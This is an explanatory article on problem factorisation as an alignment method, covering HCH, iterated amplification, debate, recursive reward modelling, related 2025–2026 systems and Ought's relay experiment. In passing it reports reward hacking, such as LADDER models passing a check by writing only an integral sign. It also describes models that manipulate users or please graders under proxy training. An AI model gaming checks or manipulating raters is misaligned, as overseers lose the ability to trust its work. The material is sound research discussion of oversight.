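# Problem factorisation as an alignment strategy and its critiques

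## What is problem factorisation, and why might it make AI safer?

Problem factorisation, also called task decomposition, means splitting a task into subtasks, having people or AI models complete them separately, and combining the results. Companies and armies have long divided labour in roughly this way. AI safety researchers want to use it to train and supervise AI systems on work that no single person can do or judge. They hope that a system assembled from small, checkable pieces will stay under human control as it grows more capable.

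### The supervision problem

To train a machine learning system, developers need some way to tell good behaviour from bad. In Go, the rules determine who won. People can label photographs, and they can watch an attempt at driving and rate it. These methods stop working when a task is too hard. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call a task "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither perform it nor understand it well enough to judge an AI's performance. Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Developers could in principle wait for results, such as economic growth several years later, but this is far too slow for training.

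Developers in this position tend to use a proxy such as user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with being useful. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a system that optimises hard for satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Training on what people can see rewards the system for controlling what they see. The missing signal is therefore a safety problem as well as a practical one.

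Another approach would be to infer what people want from their behaviour and train on the inferred goal. But for tasks beyond human scale, the developer would need to know what people would want if they could think far longer and more clearly, which nobody has observed.

Problem factorisation is one family of scalable oversight methods, which are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes on scalable oversight, treats it separately from adversarial techniques, in which AI systems criticise one another's work so that a person can see the flaws.

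### Two designs for a transit system

Suppose a city has two designs for a public transit system and wants to know which is better. An AI trained to imitate human judgements would inherit human mistakes, which may be large. An AI trained on how transit systems turn out in the long run would have to wait about ten years for each new piece of data. Christiano and colleagues use this case to show what splitting looks like. A shortened version of their tree, with the entries reworded as questions, runs as follows:

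```
Which of the two designs is better?
├── Which is more useful?
│   ├── Which routes and groups of riders does each serve well or badly?
│   ├── How much capacity will each have, and how many will use it?
│   └── How often will each be delayed or out of service?
├── Which costs less in total?
│   ├── What will each cost to build?
│   │   ├── What did comparable projects cost?
│   │   └── How does this project differ from them?
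│   ├── What will each cost to maintain?
│   └── How should costs now weigh against costs later?
│       ├── What interest would the city pay on its debt?
│       └── How much do we care about the present over the future?
└── What could go wrong with each?
```

A subtask is self-contained when someone who knows nothing about the larger task can solve it. The question about interest on the city's debt is nearly self-contained, because an analyst could answer it without knowing about the tram. The question of how this project differs from comparable ones is less so, because the analyst needs to know the design and which projects a colleague chose for the comparison. Even a tidy tree like this one has both kinds of question near the bottom.

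Nobody in the tree has to read everything. If the designs fill hundreds of pages, the person at the top can ask about the risks in each chapter separately, and each question can go to somebody who sees only that chapter.

The next step, recombination, turns the answers to the subtasks into an answer to the original question. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of waiting are worth how many millions in construction, and which risks the city should accept. These value judgements matter to the proposal because the city has no external measure of a good answer. If a reliable score for transit systems existed, developers could skip the decomposition and have an AI search for the design it predicted would score best. Christiano and colleagues argue that the goal is implicit in how a person splits the question and weighs the answers, so a model that learns to do the same learns the goal along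 with the skill. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the research, presents the method as a way to specify a complicated goal by demonstrating how to break a task up, without labelled data or a reward function.

### HCH

In January 2016 Paul Christiano described an imaginary arrangement that takes splitting problems to the limit. He called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested.

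In one thought experiment, an analyst has an hour to answer a question and can use a machine that answers questions instantly. For any question the analyst types in, the machine returns exactly the answer the analyst would give with an hour to spend and the same machine to use. In effect, each subquestion goes to a fresh copy of the analyst, who knows the subquestion but not why anyone asked it.

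For the transit question, the analyst at the top would ask which design costs less. A copy receives that question and asks what each design will cost to build. A second copy receives the building question and asks what comparable projects cost. A third copy can look up those costs, so they answer without using the machine, and the branch ends there. Each copy above combines the answers the machine returned and passes one answer up, until the analyst at the top has enough to choose a design.

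The branches end only if the copies behave sensibly. An analyst who types every question back into the machine creates an endless chain of copies, none of whom does any work. Analysts can avoid this by answering whatever they can and asking the machine only questions easier than their own. A subtler problem is a loop, in which the copy answering question A asks question B and the copy answering B asks A. The definition of HCH then no longer determines a single answer, and some of the answers consistent with it may be bad. One such answer would be a message so persuasive that every copy who reads it passes it on.

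If every copy asks *b* subquestions and the tree has *d* levels below the top, the bottom level holds *b*<sup>*d*</sup> questions. With two subquestions each and ten levels, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 questions at the bottom and 2,047 in the whole tree, including the original. If each copy works for only fifteen minutes, together they do about 512 hours of work. Ten subquestions each over ten levels gives ten billion questions at the bottom, and two subquestions each over a hundred levels gives about 10<sup>30</sup>.

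Nobody can run a tree like that, or stop time for one analyst while a billion others think, so HCH serves as a target. It gives a fairly exact meaning to the vague phrase "what this person would conclude with unlimited help". A training method called iterated amplification tries to approximate HCH with a model, without ever building the full tree.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, designed a version that people could try, and presented it to several AI research groups in the spring of 2018. Each participant gets a workspace containing one question and has a short time limit, such as fifteen minutes. Participants can write notes, reply, or send subquestions to other participants, dividing a fixed budget among the subquestions they send. They can also send pointers to things too long to type out, such as the plot of a novel, and the recipient opens only as much as necessary. Apart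 from these messages, the workspaces are isolated from one another. No participant builds up a private understanding of the whole problem over days or weeks, so whatever the group knows has to be written down.

### The case for safety

Ought calls this approach factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* defines the term as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", and contrasts two ways to build an AI system. Developers can optimise the whole system for its final results, or they can build it from steps that people understand, and supervise each step directly.

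Developers who supervise only a system's results can't tell what it was trying to do. Two models can give the same advice about trams while one aims to help the city and the other aims to please whoever does the grading. They may not behave differently until they face a situation the developers never tested.

A factored system is easier to oversee. Each unit (a person or model call that handles one question) does a job small enough for people to demonstrate and check, and the units communicate in messages that people can read. The factored system could therefore make a bad decision about the transit system only through a series of steps, each of which a careful person would endorse if they saw only that step. It would also inherit people's uncertainty about hard questions, such as how much weight future riders deserve, so its designers would not have to settle those questions in advance and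 write the answers into a reward function.

This is a good reason to expect fewer disasters, but it is not a guarantee, and Ought never claimed it was. A long chain of reasonable steps can lead to an unreasonable conclusion. The argument also applies only to the tree itself. A model trained to reproduce the tree's answers with less computation may reach them in a way that no person has inspected.

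Researchers disagree about how good the units have to be. On the more demanding view, every unit must be aligned, meaning it must actually pursue what the people at the top want. But a unit at the bottom can't pursue aims it hasn't been told about. The task is no longer divided if designers send every unit the full context, and to write down every trade-off a unit might meet, they would first have to solve the original problem of specifying human values.

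On the less demanding view, a unit only needs to be cheap to run and honest. This seems right for looking things up, since a unit that finds out what comparable tram lines cost needs no opinion on the future of the city. The view is less convincing for value judgements, which can appear even at the bottom of the transit tree. "How much do we care about the present over the future?" sits there, under financing costs, and is as pure a value judgement as any in the tree. A designer who wants merely honest units has to find such questions and move them up to someone with the authority to answer them.

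Christiano's position differs from both. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, an exchange with Yudkowsky, he denies that his argument is "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He says misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures inside a system. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such pressure, join them in a way that adds capability without adding the pressure, and repeat. The plan therefore depends mostly on how the agents are joined. This is a more careful claim than "good parts make a good whole", but it is harder to check, because an overseer has to know what dangerous optimisation would look like in a large group of agents and then show that it is absent. Yudkowsky doubts the plan would get that far, because he does not see how a large group of modestly intelligent agents could add up to a powerful understanding unless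 they were in effect running the code of a powerful AI that none of them understood.

### Competence and safety are separate claims

Yudkowsky's doubt conflates two requirements of the strategy. A divided system has to be competent enough to be worth using in place of an ordinary model, and it has to stay safe at that level of competence. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A tree in which every unit replies "I don't know" is safe but useless, while a tree whose units follow any instruction from below might solve hard problems but would also follow a harmful instruction. The two requirements also conflict in practice, since more cautious units will solve fewer problems.

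Christiano and colleagues base their case for competence on one assumption, that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy alone. They think this is likely because human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model have no careers to protect. The answers to the subquestions need only help a little, even if the division of work is very wasteful, because training can build on small gains.

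In principle, problem factorisation can solve any problem that a computer program can solve, because people in Ought's workspaces could carry out the program by hand, one small step per person. If a tree fails at such a problem, it is because nobody working in fifteen-minute pieces came up with the right steps. This is only partly reassuring, since finding the right steps is most of what solving a hard problem involves.

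### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is a more precise version of the competence claim. Informally, the hypothesis is that people can split any task repeatedly until each piece is small enough for one person to do. The exact statement depends on which scheme is meant to use the pieces.

To state the hypothesis for HCH, one must first specify which person fills the tree, how long each copy may think, and what kinds of message the copies may send. The hypothesis is then that this version of HCH correctly answers every question in some chosen set. This is barely more than the claim that HCH works. It is hard to be more precise because the person inside the tree chooses how to split each question, and nobody has a formula for how people do that.

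The other scheme is debate, in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Developers train the systems to win, in the hope that a judge who could not find the answer alone can still tell which side has the better case.

The hypothesis is easier to state for an idealised version of debate. The first debater gives an answer and explains it with a list of statements that the debater claims imply it. The opponent picks one statement from the list, the first debater explains it in the same way, and this repeats until the first debater stops. The judge then considers only the last statement, and the first debater wins only if the judge can confidently verify it.

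Let *D*<sub>0</sub> be the set of true statements that the judge can verify directly. Let *D*<sub>1</sub> contain *D*<sub>0</sub> plus every statement that can be explained using only statements in *D*<sub>0</sub>. Each later set extends the previous one in the same way. The hypothesis for debate is that the correct answer to every question in the chosen set belongs to some *D*<sub>n</sub>. If so, an honest debater with unlimited skill can always win, because whichever statement the opponent challenges, the explanations eventually reach something the judge can check. Even then, a dishonest debater might also be able to win.

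Debate can succeed where HCH fails, because debate needs a good explanation to exist and to be known to a very capable debater, while HCH needs ordinary people to discover one. This difference doesn't matter for working out 987 × 123, because everyone splits the multiplication in much the same way. It can matter for the question of whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. The classic proof depends on a single subquestion, whether one can use any finite list of primes to construct a prime that is missing from it. (Multiply the listed primes together and add one. No prime on the list divides the result, so the result has a prime factor from outside the list.) A judge with school mathematics can follow this in a few minutes, but a person who has never seen the proof may not think to ask the subquestion. Christiano and colleagues describe a related difference: in their method an independent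 copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate the answers come from a debater with a position to defend.

HCH can try to make up for this with an enormous number of copies of the analyst. They can try thousands of useless approaches, or spend whole branches of the tree on how best to approach the problem. Ought set out to learn whether that is enough for problems that normally take someone years of study. Stuhlmüller, Ought's president and founder, said in a talk that its long-run aim was machine learning that helps with open-ended questions such as "Should I get this medical procedure?", where developers have no clear metric and cannot easily give feedback. Ought chose test problems on which splitting seemed most likely to fail. One kind was the puzzle that a person gives up on at night and solves in the shower the next morning. Ought wanted to know whether a group could solve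 such a puzzle if no member worked on it for more than fifteen minutes.

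## How does iterated amplification train a model from decomposed questions?

Iterated amplification replaces almost all of the HCH tree with a machine learning model. An overseer splits a question once into subquestions, the current model answers them, and the overseer combines the results into one answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly, which makes it more useful to the overseer on harder questions.

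Christiano and colleagues published the algorithm in 2018 and tested it on five small computing problems, using networks that were tiny by current standards. Several groups took up parts of the scheme again in 2025 and 2026.

### The algorithm

In iterated amplification, a human overseer, H, works with several copies of a model, X. Together they form the amplified system, Amplify(X). To answer a question Q, H asks X a subquestion and reads the reply before choosing the next subquestion. After a set number of subquestions, H gives a final answer A.

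In the next step, distillation, X learns to predict A from Q alone by ordinary supervised learning on pairs of questions and answers. A neural network may need millions of these pairs, more than any person could help produce, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. H′ only has to learn which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude from the replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning whole tasks.

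Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers a much larger sample of questions with help from X.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

The processes have to overlap because H's job changes as X improves. Early in training, X replies at random, and H has to work with nonsense. Later, most replies are right. If H′ trained only on the early records, it would learn to combine the kind of replies X no longer gives.

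At the start, H can answer only the questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns those answers too. X imitates the amplified system, which itself contains X, so the target changes as X improves. In the experiments, X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right at once. To make training more stable, Christiano and colleagues had the amplified system consult an average of X's recent versions instead of the newest one.

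AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned through a similar cycle, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains in detail. The program's network played better when it searched through thousands of possible continuations, and it then trained to predict the moves that the search favoured. But AlphaGo Zero also trained on who won each game, which the rules of Go determine.

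Iterated amplification uses no outside reward because the way the human, H, splits questions and combines answers defines the task. True information enters only at the lowest level of the decomposition, where H can look up simple facts. If H combines those facts in the wrong way, the model, X, will learn the wrong task, and nothing in the training will reveal the mistake.

### Thirteen shuffles, worked by hand

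One of the five problems concerns permutations. A permutation is a rule that rearranges a set of items, sending each item to a different place. Take the numbers from 1 to 8 and a permutation σ that moves them like this:

1 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 6 → 1

Applying σ once to 1 gives 4, and applying it twice gives 2. The question is where 1 ends up after thirteen applications.

To apply σ an even number of times, H splits the applications into two equal halves and does one after the other. For an odd number, H sets one application aside, splits the rest in the same way, and does the remaining one at the end. So 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, then 6 = 3 + 3, and 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. H can look up a single application of σ, which always gives the correct answer, and passes anything longer to X.

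```
Apply σ three times to 1        (3 = 1 + 1 + 1)
├── once to 1        → 4        H looks it up
├── once to 4        → 2        H looks it up
└── once to 2        → 7        H looks it up

Apply σ six times to 1          (6 = 3 + 3)
├── three times to 1 → 7        X answers
└── three times to 7 → 8        X answers

Apply σ thirteen times to 1     (13 = 6 + 6 + 1)
├── six times to 1   → 8        X answers
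├── six times to 8   → 5        X answers
└── once to 5        → 3        H looks it up
```

X learns the three blocks separately, and can only learn them from the top down. H can work out three applications without help, so X gets reliable training on those first. Once X can answer them directly, H can use X to work out six. When H gets the question about thirteen, X must already give the right answer for six applications to 1 and for six applications to 8, because nobody splits those questions again at that point.

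A mistake by X carries over into H's answer. Suppose X wrongly replies that six applications of σ take 1 to 7. H then asks where six applications take 7, gets the correct reply of 4, looks up where σ sends 4, and reports 2 instead of 3. H has no way to notice the error. X will then train on this wrong answer until its answers about six applications improve.

If H split every question down to single applications, the question about thirteen applications would need two questions about six, four about three, and thirteen lookups. During training, Christiano and colleagues split questions only one step at a time and rely on X to answer the resulting subquestions, so they never build the full tree.

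### The five toy tasks

The experiments used a short program as H instead of a person. The last column shows how many times each experiment called the program to split a question.

| Task | Typical question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half, then one more if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
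| Sequential assignments | What is the value of *x*, if *x* is a function of *y* and *z*, and so on through 64 definitions? | Find *y*, find *z*, then look up the function | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains *x*? | Find a point on the way to a labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all binary strings that fit `0**1**`? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
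| Shortest path | How many steps is it from *x* to *y* in a network of one-way links? | Find the first stop on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

In the shortest-path rule, H finds the first stop by asking X that same question, comparing the reply with another candidate, such as a random neighbour, and keeping the closer one. In HCH, this would start an endless chain of copies passing on the same question. Training avoids this because the question goes to the current X, which always returns an answer, so the rule can improve X's guess a little at a time.

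Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning on the true answers. X learned all five tasks through amplification, with at worst a modest slowdown, which was the result they wanted. Amplification is for cases where nobody has the true answers, so OpenAI said it aimed to match supervised learning with less information and did not expect to beat it.

Amplification needed far less expert input than supervised learning, which needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, roughly a thousandth as many. That figure counts only calls to H. X still trained on tens of millions of questions and answers, which H′ and earlier versions of X produced.

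Iterated amplification roughly doubles the total computation per question. Producing one training pair takes three to ten calls each to X and H′. X then trains on each pair about ten times before the system discards it, so producing a pair takes about as much computation as learning from it.

These results provide very little evidence about whether the method would work on something like the transit system. The researchers wrote perfect decompositions by hand into the program for H. OpenAI explained that it did not use an actual person because doing so would have introduced complications, and that it planned to use one later. All five tasks also have exact solutions that a conventional program can compute, which let the researchers measure accuracy but removed the difficulty that motivates the method. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments do not show whether people can split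 interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which they would do it.

They also list a less obvious requirement, that the questions X practises on include every kind of subquestion H might ask. If the training set asked only about thirteen applications of σ, X would never learn to answer questions about six, and H would keep getting useless replies. For permutations, the researchers could choose the mix of questions so that questions about the halves came up often enough. With a transit system, the designer would have to foresee that a question about trams leads to one about municipal debt, and give X enough practice on municipal debt.

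### Training discards the tree

The tree of subquestions is used only to generate training data. Once trained, X answers the question about thirteen applications directly, without a subquestion about six, and nobody can inspect its intermediate steps.

X may not follow H's rule internally. In the example above, σ returns every number to its starting place after eight applications, so thirteen applications have the same effect as five. H's rule doesn't use this shortcut, and H sees only one fact about the permutation at a time. But X processes the whole permutation before answering, so it could learn to use the length of the cycle. Christiano and colleagues expect that X's learned procedure will generally not mirror the decomposition, and that X may learn to treat problems holistically.

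They regard it as an advantage that the trained model doesn't have to follow the tree of subquestions. Many interesting problems can be divided into easier parts, but solving those parts independently may be far less efficient than looking at the whole. A model that had to follow the tree would be subject to that inefficiency in every answer. The drawback is that the finished model has no readable messages between units. Whether it stays safe without them is a separate question from whether its answers are correct.

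### Why a small gain might be enough

Christiano and colleagues require only that the collaboration between H and the copies of X help "at all". A team of ten copies that did only 10% more work than one copy would still be useful in training, because X can learn to match the team's output alone, and ten copies of the improved X can form the next team. The copies can also work one after another, so a task that is hard to do in parallel poses no special problem.

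The argument also requires collaboration to add more accuracy in each round than distillation loses, because X never matches the amplified system perfectly. If collaboration adds ten points and distillation loses four, X gains six, but if collaboration adds only three, X loses one. Collaboration must also keep helping as questions get harder. If a team helps with easy questions but not with the hardest ones, X will improve until it reaches the hardest ones and then stop.

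AlphaGo Zero shows how large the remaining gap can be. After forty days of training, its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search. According to Forethought, the program was rated 5,185 with search, far above any human player, and 3,055 when the network chose moves without it, about the level of a human professional. Distillation had made the network very strong, but most of the program's superhuman play still depended on search.

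### Recursive reward modelling

In the same year, DeepMind researchers proposed a similar method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018). A model learns to predict which results a user will approve of, then rewards an agent for producing them. For work that the user can't judge unaided, each trained agent helps the user evaluate the next, more capable one. If the new agent writes fantasy novels, for example, earlier agents might summarise the plot and check the grammar. The user splits up the evaluation but leaves the agent free to write however it likes. The method relies on evaluation being easier than production, and on the user evaluating every aspect of the work, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues describe the method as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation, and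 they leave open whether small mistakes by one agent cause larger mistakes in the next. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed both among the methods proposed but not evaluated on realistic tasks, although OpenAI had by then trained models to summarise whole books from summaries of their parts.

### Models that train on their own composed answers

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original algorithm, which it cites as a precedent. A model answers the parts of a problem, a rule combines the answers, and the model is trained to give the combined answer directly. The process then repeats with harder problems. As in the 2018 algorithm, training uses no reference answers for the harder problems, and the finished model works without the decomposition. However, the researchers supply the decompositions instead of having a human overseer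 or H′ choose them.

Their analysis gives a more precise version of the claim that any benefit from collaboration is enough. Let ε be the probability that the model gets at least one part wrong, and let ξ be the probability that the combined answer would be wrong even if every part were right. The second kind of error can happen when a model adds long numbers in blocks and a carry crosses from one block to the next. The combined answer is wrong with probability at most ε + ξ. If that sum is smaller than the model's error rate when it answers the whole problem directly, the combined answers are more accurate training data than the direct ones.

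ε matters a great deal in practice. In one experiment small networks learned to find routes through chains of rooms, starting from single rooms and adding one room per round. A network that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on chains of two to thirteen rooms after twelve rounds. A network that began with 79.9% reached only 19.4%. The initial difference of about 20 points had tripled.

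Shin and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on whether practice covers the subquestions. They trained a two-billion-parameter language model to write chains of Unix commands. The model practised every command singly, but 30 commands never appeared in its training chains. It scored 88% on chains of the other commands, including chains longer than any in training. Practising a command singly did not guarantee that the model could use it in a chain, as accuracy fell to 73% when a chain included one of the 30 commands and to 46% when it contained only those commands.

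Question answering gave a more encouraging result. A typical question asks in what year the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, so the model has to identify George III before it can look for the date. In the first round, only 45% of the smallest model's combined answers were correct, and 65% of the largest model's. All the models still improved when trained on these answers, while models trained on their own direct answers improved little.

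### Outside checks return

Other recent systems also split problems into parts, but they add an external test of the answer, which iterated amplification was meant to do without. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used a general language model to divide a theorem into smaller statements and a much smaller model to prove each one. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results. The researchers selected theorems that the small model could not prove whole but whose parts it could prove separately. They combined the proofs of the parts into several hundred complete proofs, trained a single model on them, and then rewarded it for every further proof that Lean accepted.

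Ren and colleagues also found that, during training, the model's proofs often departed from the decomposition in its own preliminary reasoning, much as one would expect from the 2018 paper. But when they penalised these departures early in training, accuracy rose, most of all on complex theorems. So being free to abandon a decomposition is not always an advantage, at least when the decomposition is good and the problem takes many steps.

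*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) drops recombination. Its model takes a difficult integral, generates simpler ones, then simpler versions of those, and trains on all of them. The simpler integrals are only practice, because their solutions don't combine into a solution of the original. Answers that pass a numerical check earn a reward. The method raised a three-billion-parameter model's score on undergraduate integrals from 1% to 82%, but in early runs models passed the check by writing only an integral sign. Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters against such tricks. This is a harmless example of the problem with proxies that led Christiano to look for a method without an external reward.

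In *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a model debate the same question over a number of rounds, and a single model, usually a smaller one, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The single model improved by 4.8% on average and performed slightly worse than the full group, but took a fraction of the compute to run. *AgentArk* keeps only iterated amplification's step of distilling a group into one model. It doesn't divide questions into subquestions, and it uses known correct answers to select which debates to learn from.

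Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced a family of open models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", though amplification here means spending more computation on each answer, through longer reasoning, checking, or several attempts. The model then learns to reach the better answer with less computation. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion parameters, and the company reports that this model's reasoning chains are 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a comparable model.

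Deep Cogito calls its recipe an alignment strategy and advertises that the overseer's intelligence doesn't limit it. The original scheme was also meant to exceed what an overseer could do alone, but the model got its goal from how the overseer split questions and weighed the answers. Deep Cogito's recipe has no such overseer, and its published results are capability test scores, which can't show whether a model has the right goals.

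### How far the cycle can go

If each round of amplification makes the next more effective, repeating the process could in principle produce very rapid progress. Forethought considers this a plausible way for language models to improve their own general intelligence, but warns that the process may level off early, take too long per round, or require ever larger models to absorb each round's gains.

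*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports an experiment designed to distinguish steady improvement from accelerating improvement. A language model generated solutions to string-manipulation puzzles and trained on those that an exact checker confirmed. It improved in each round, but the gains did not accelerate. When both versions had many attempts at each puzzle, the original model solved more puzzles than the trained one. Training apparently made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, but did little to help it solve others.

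Decomposition may get around this limit, because combining answers can produce one that the model would almost never reach in a single attempt. Shin and colleagues found such a case when they trained a network to apply five string operations in a row. When they rewarded only correct results, the network learned nothing, even with twice the compute, because it never produced a correct result. They then briefly trained it on answers combined from single operations. Only 77% of those answers were right, but afterwards the same reward-based training improved the network steadily.

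## Can hard problems be split into parts that are solved separately?

People could carry out any computer program by hand, with each person doing one small step. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, offers a stronger argument that hard problems can be split. A judge of modest ability can settle questions whose full solution nobody could read, as long as capable helpers direct the judge to the right place.

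### What a limited judge can settle

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) analyses debate by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can settle only the questions that such an algorithm can answer. It can settle more if a helper supplies an answer, since many answers are easier to check than to find. It can settle still more if an opponent may then attack the answer, and each extra round of argument seems to add further questions.

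Counting prime numbers is a clear example. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss how many primes there are below 64. The correct count is 18, but Alice claims 19. She must then state how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 19, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until the range contains a single number.

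| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 11 below 32, and 8 from 32 up | 32 to 63 (really 7) |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 4 below 48, and 4 from 48 up | 48 to 63 (really 3) |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 1 below 56, and 3 from 56 up | 56 to 63 (really 2) |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 below 60, and 1 from 60 up | 56 to 59 (really 1) |
| 56 to 59 | 2 | 1 below 58, and 1 from 58 up | 56 to 57 (really 0) |
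| 56 to 57 | 1 | 56 is not prime, 57 is | 57 |

Alice loses because 57 is 3 × 19. The judge has done six additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one row to the table, so a debate about the primes below 2<sup>1000</sup> would take a thousand rounds, even though no computer could check all the numbers in that range one at a time. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to dispute.

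Irving and colleagues' general result covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. For each problem in the class, some fast judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

The argument also applies to HCH and iterated amplification, because PSPACE can also be defined in terms of recursion. A copy in an HCH tree could count the primes in a range by giving each half of the range to another copy and adding their answers. To count the primes below 2<sup>1000</sup>, the tree would need an enormous number of branches but only about a thousand levels.

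*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Suppose a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, computes the answer to a question. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts them all or names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads only the name of that gate, Alice's claimed output for it, and its two inputs. Naming one of 2<sup>20</sup> gates (about a million) takes 20 bits, and the output and inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

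### Who finds the split?

All of this assumes debaters of unlimited ability, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". It also assumes a known way to split the problem. A range of numbers is easy to halve, and a circuit comes with its gates already listed, but nobody has a circuit for choosing between two transit systems. The theorem also allows a different judge for each problem, while a city can only use the judges available to it. Irving and colleagues believe that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits debate, and they leave it to experiments to find out whether people are above that threshold.

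Some natural splits fail even in theory. If a simulated process is deterministic, Alice and Bob can use the same halving method to narrow a disagreement about where it will end up to a single step. If each step includes some randomness, Alice can choose the random part so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable, and Bob can't point to a false step. Irving and colleagues knew of no natural protocol that would fix this. They also point out that human reasoning routinely uses concepts that people can't formalise, which makes it hard to reduce an argument to steps that a judge can check mechanically.

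Amplification also requires a person to think of the subquestions, a difficulty that debate avoids, as Irving and colleagues note. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,024 holiday destinations and can compare any two. In debate, Alice names one and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so debate finds the best destination in two moves. An amplification tree needs something like a knockout tournament, which takes ten levels. The tournament is slower, but it is a routine that requires no ingenuity. The person has no such routine when there are countless possible subquestions and only a few of them help.

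### The relay experiment

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber and Ought tested whether people could solve problems in short pieces. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification. Programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers expected one of these programmers, working alone, to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

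The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and started on the code. After ten minutes a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, only 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They solved four problems in 48 hours of combined work.

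The organisers say those 48 hours aren't directly comparable with the solo times. They ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and most relays stopped before anyone reached an answer, so nobody knows how long they would have taken. The volunteers were also new to this way of working and might have found better strategies with practice. The 48 hours were made up of 288 ten-minute turns, an average of about seven turns, or 72 minutes, per problem. That would not have been enough for the harder problems even without any handovers. The organisers conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than solo work on puzzles like these. Goldhaber later said that the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software, and that the experiment had not been very informative about factored cognition as a whole.

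In one chain, on a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer. On another problem, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million, which counted as a failure. The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on a problem about the digits of numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of code handled the first digit wrongly, and no player found the mistake in the ten minutes each had to understand both the problem and a large program.

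One participant remembered opening ten-page documents and needing the full ten minutes just to read them. The same person made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a programmer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. The strategy requires self-contained subtasks like this one. Debugging was harder to separate, because finding an error often meant understanding the problem and the code together.

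The relay tests some schemes better than others. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* distinguishes iteration, in which people work one after another and leave notes, from recursion, in which each person can send subquestions to others. The relay was iteration, while HCH is recursion without limit. In a recursive tree, nobody has to absorb a ten-page document, because each person receives only a subquestion. But a tree would have found the bug only if somebody had suspected that part of the program and sent it to another person to check. Ought switched to trees in 2019, using software called Mosaic that showed each participant only one subquestion.

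### Evidence from ordinary companies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the relay's failure was predictable. In 2022 he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at splitting up intellectual work. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided rant, and parts of it are unfair, but the underlying argument is serious.

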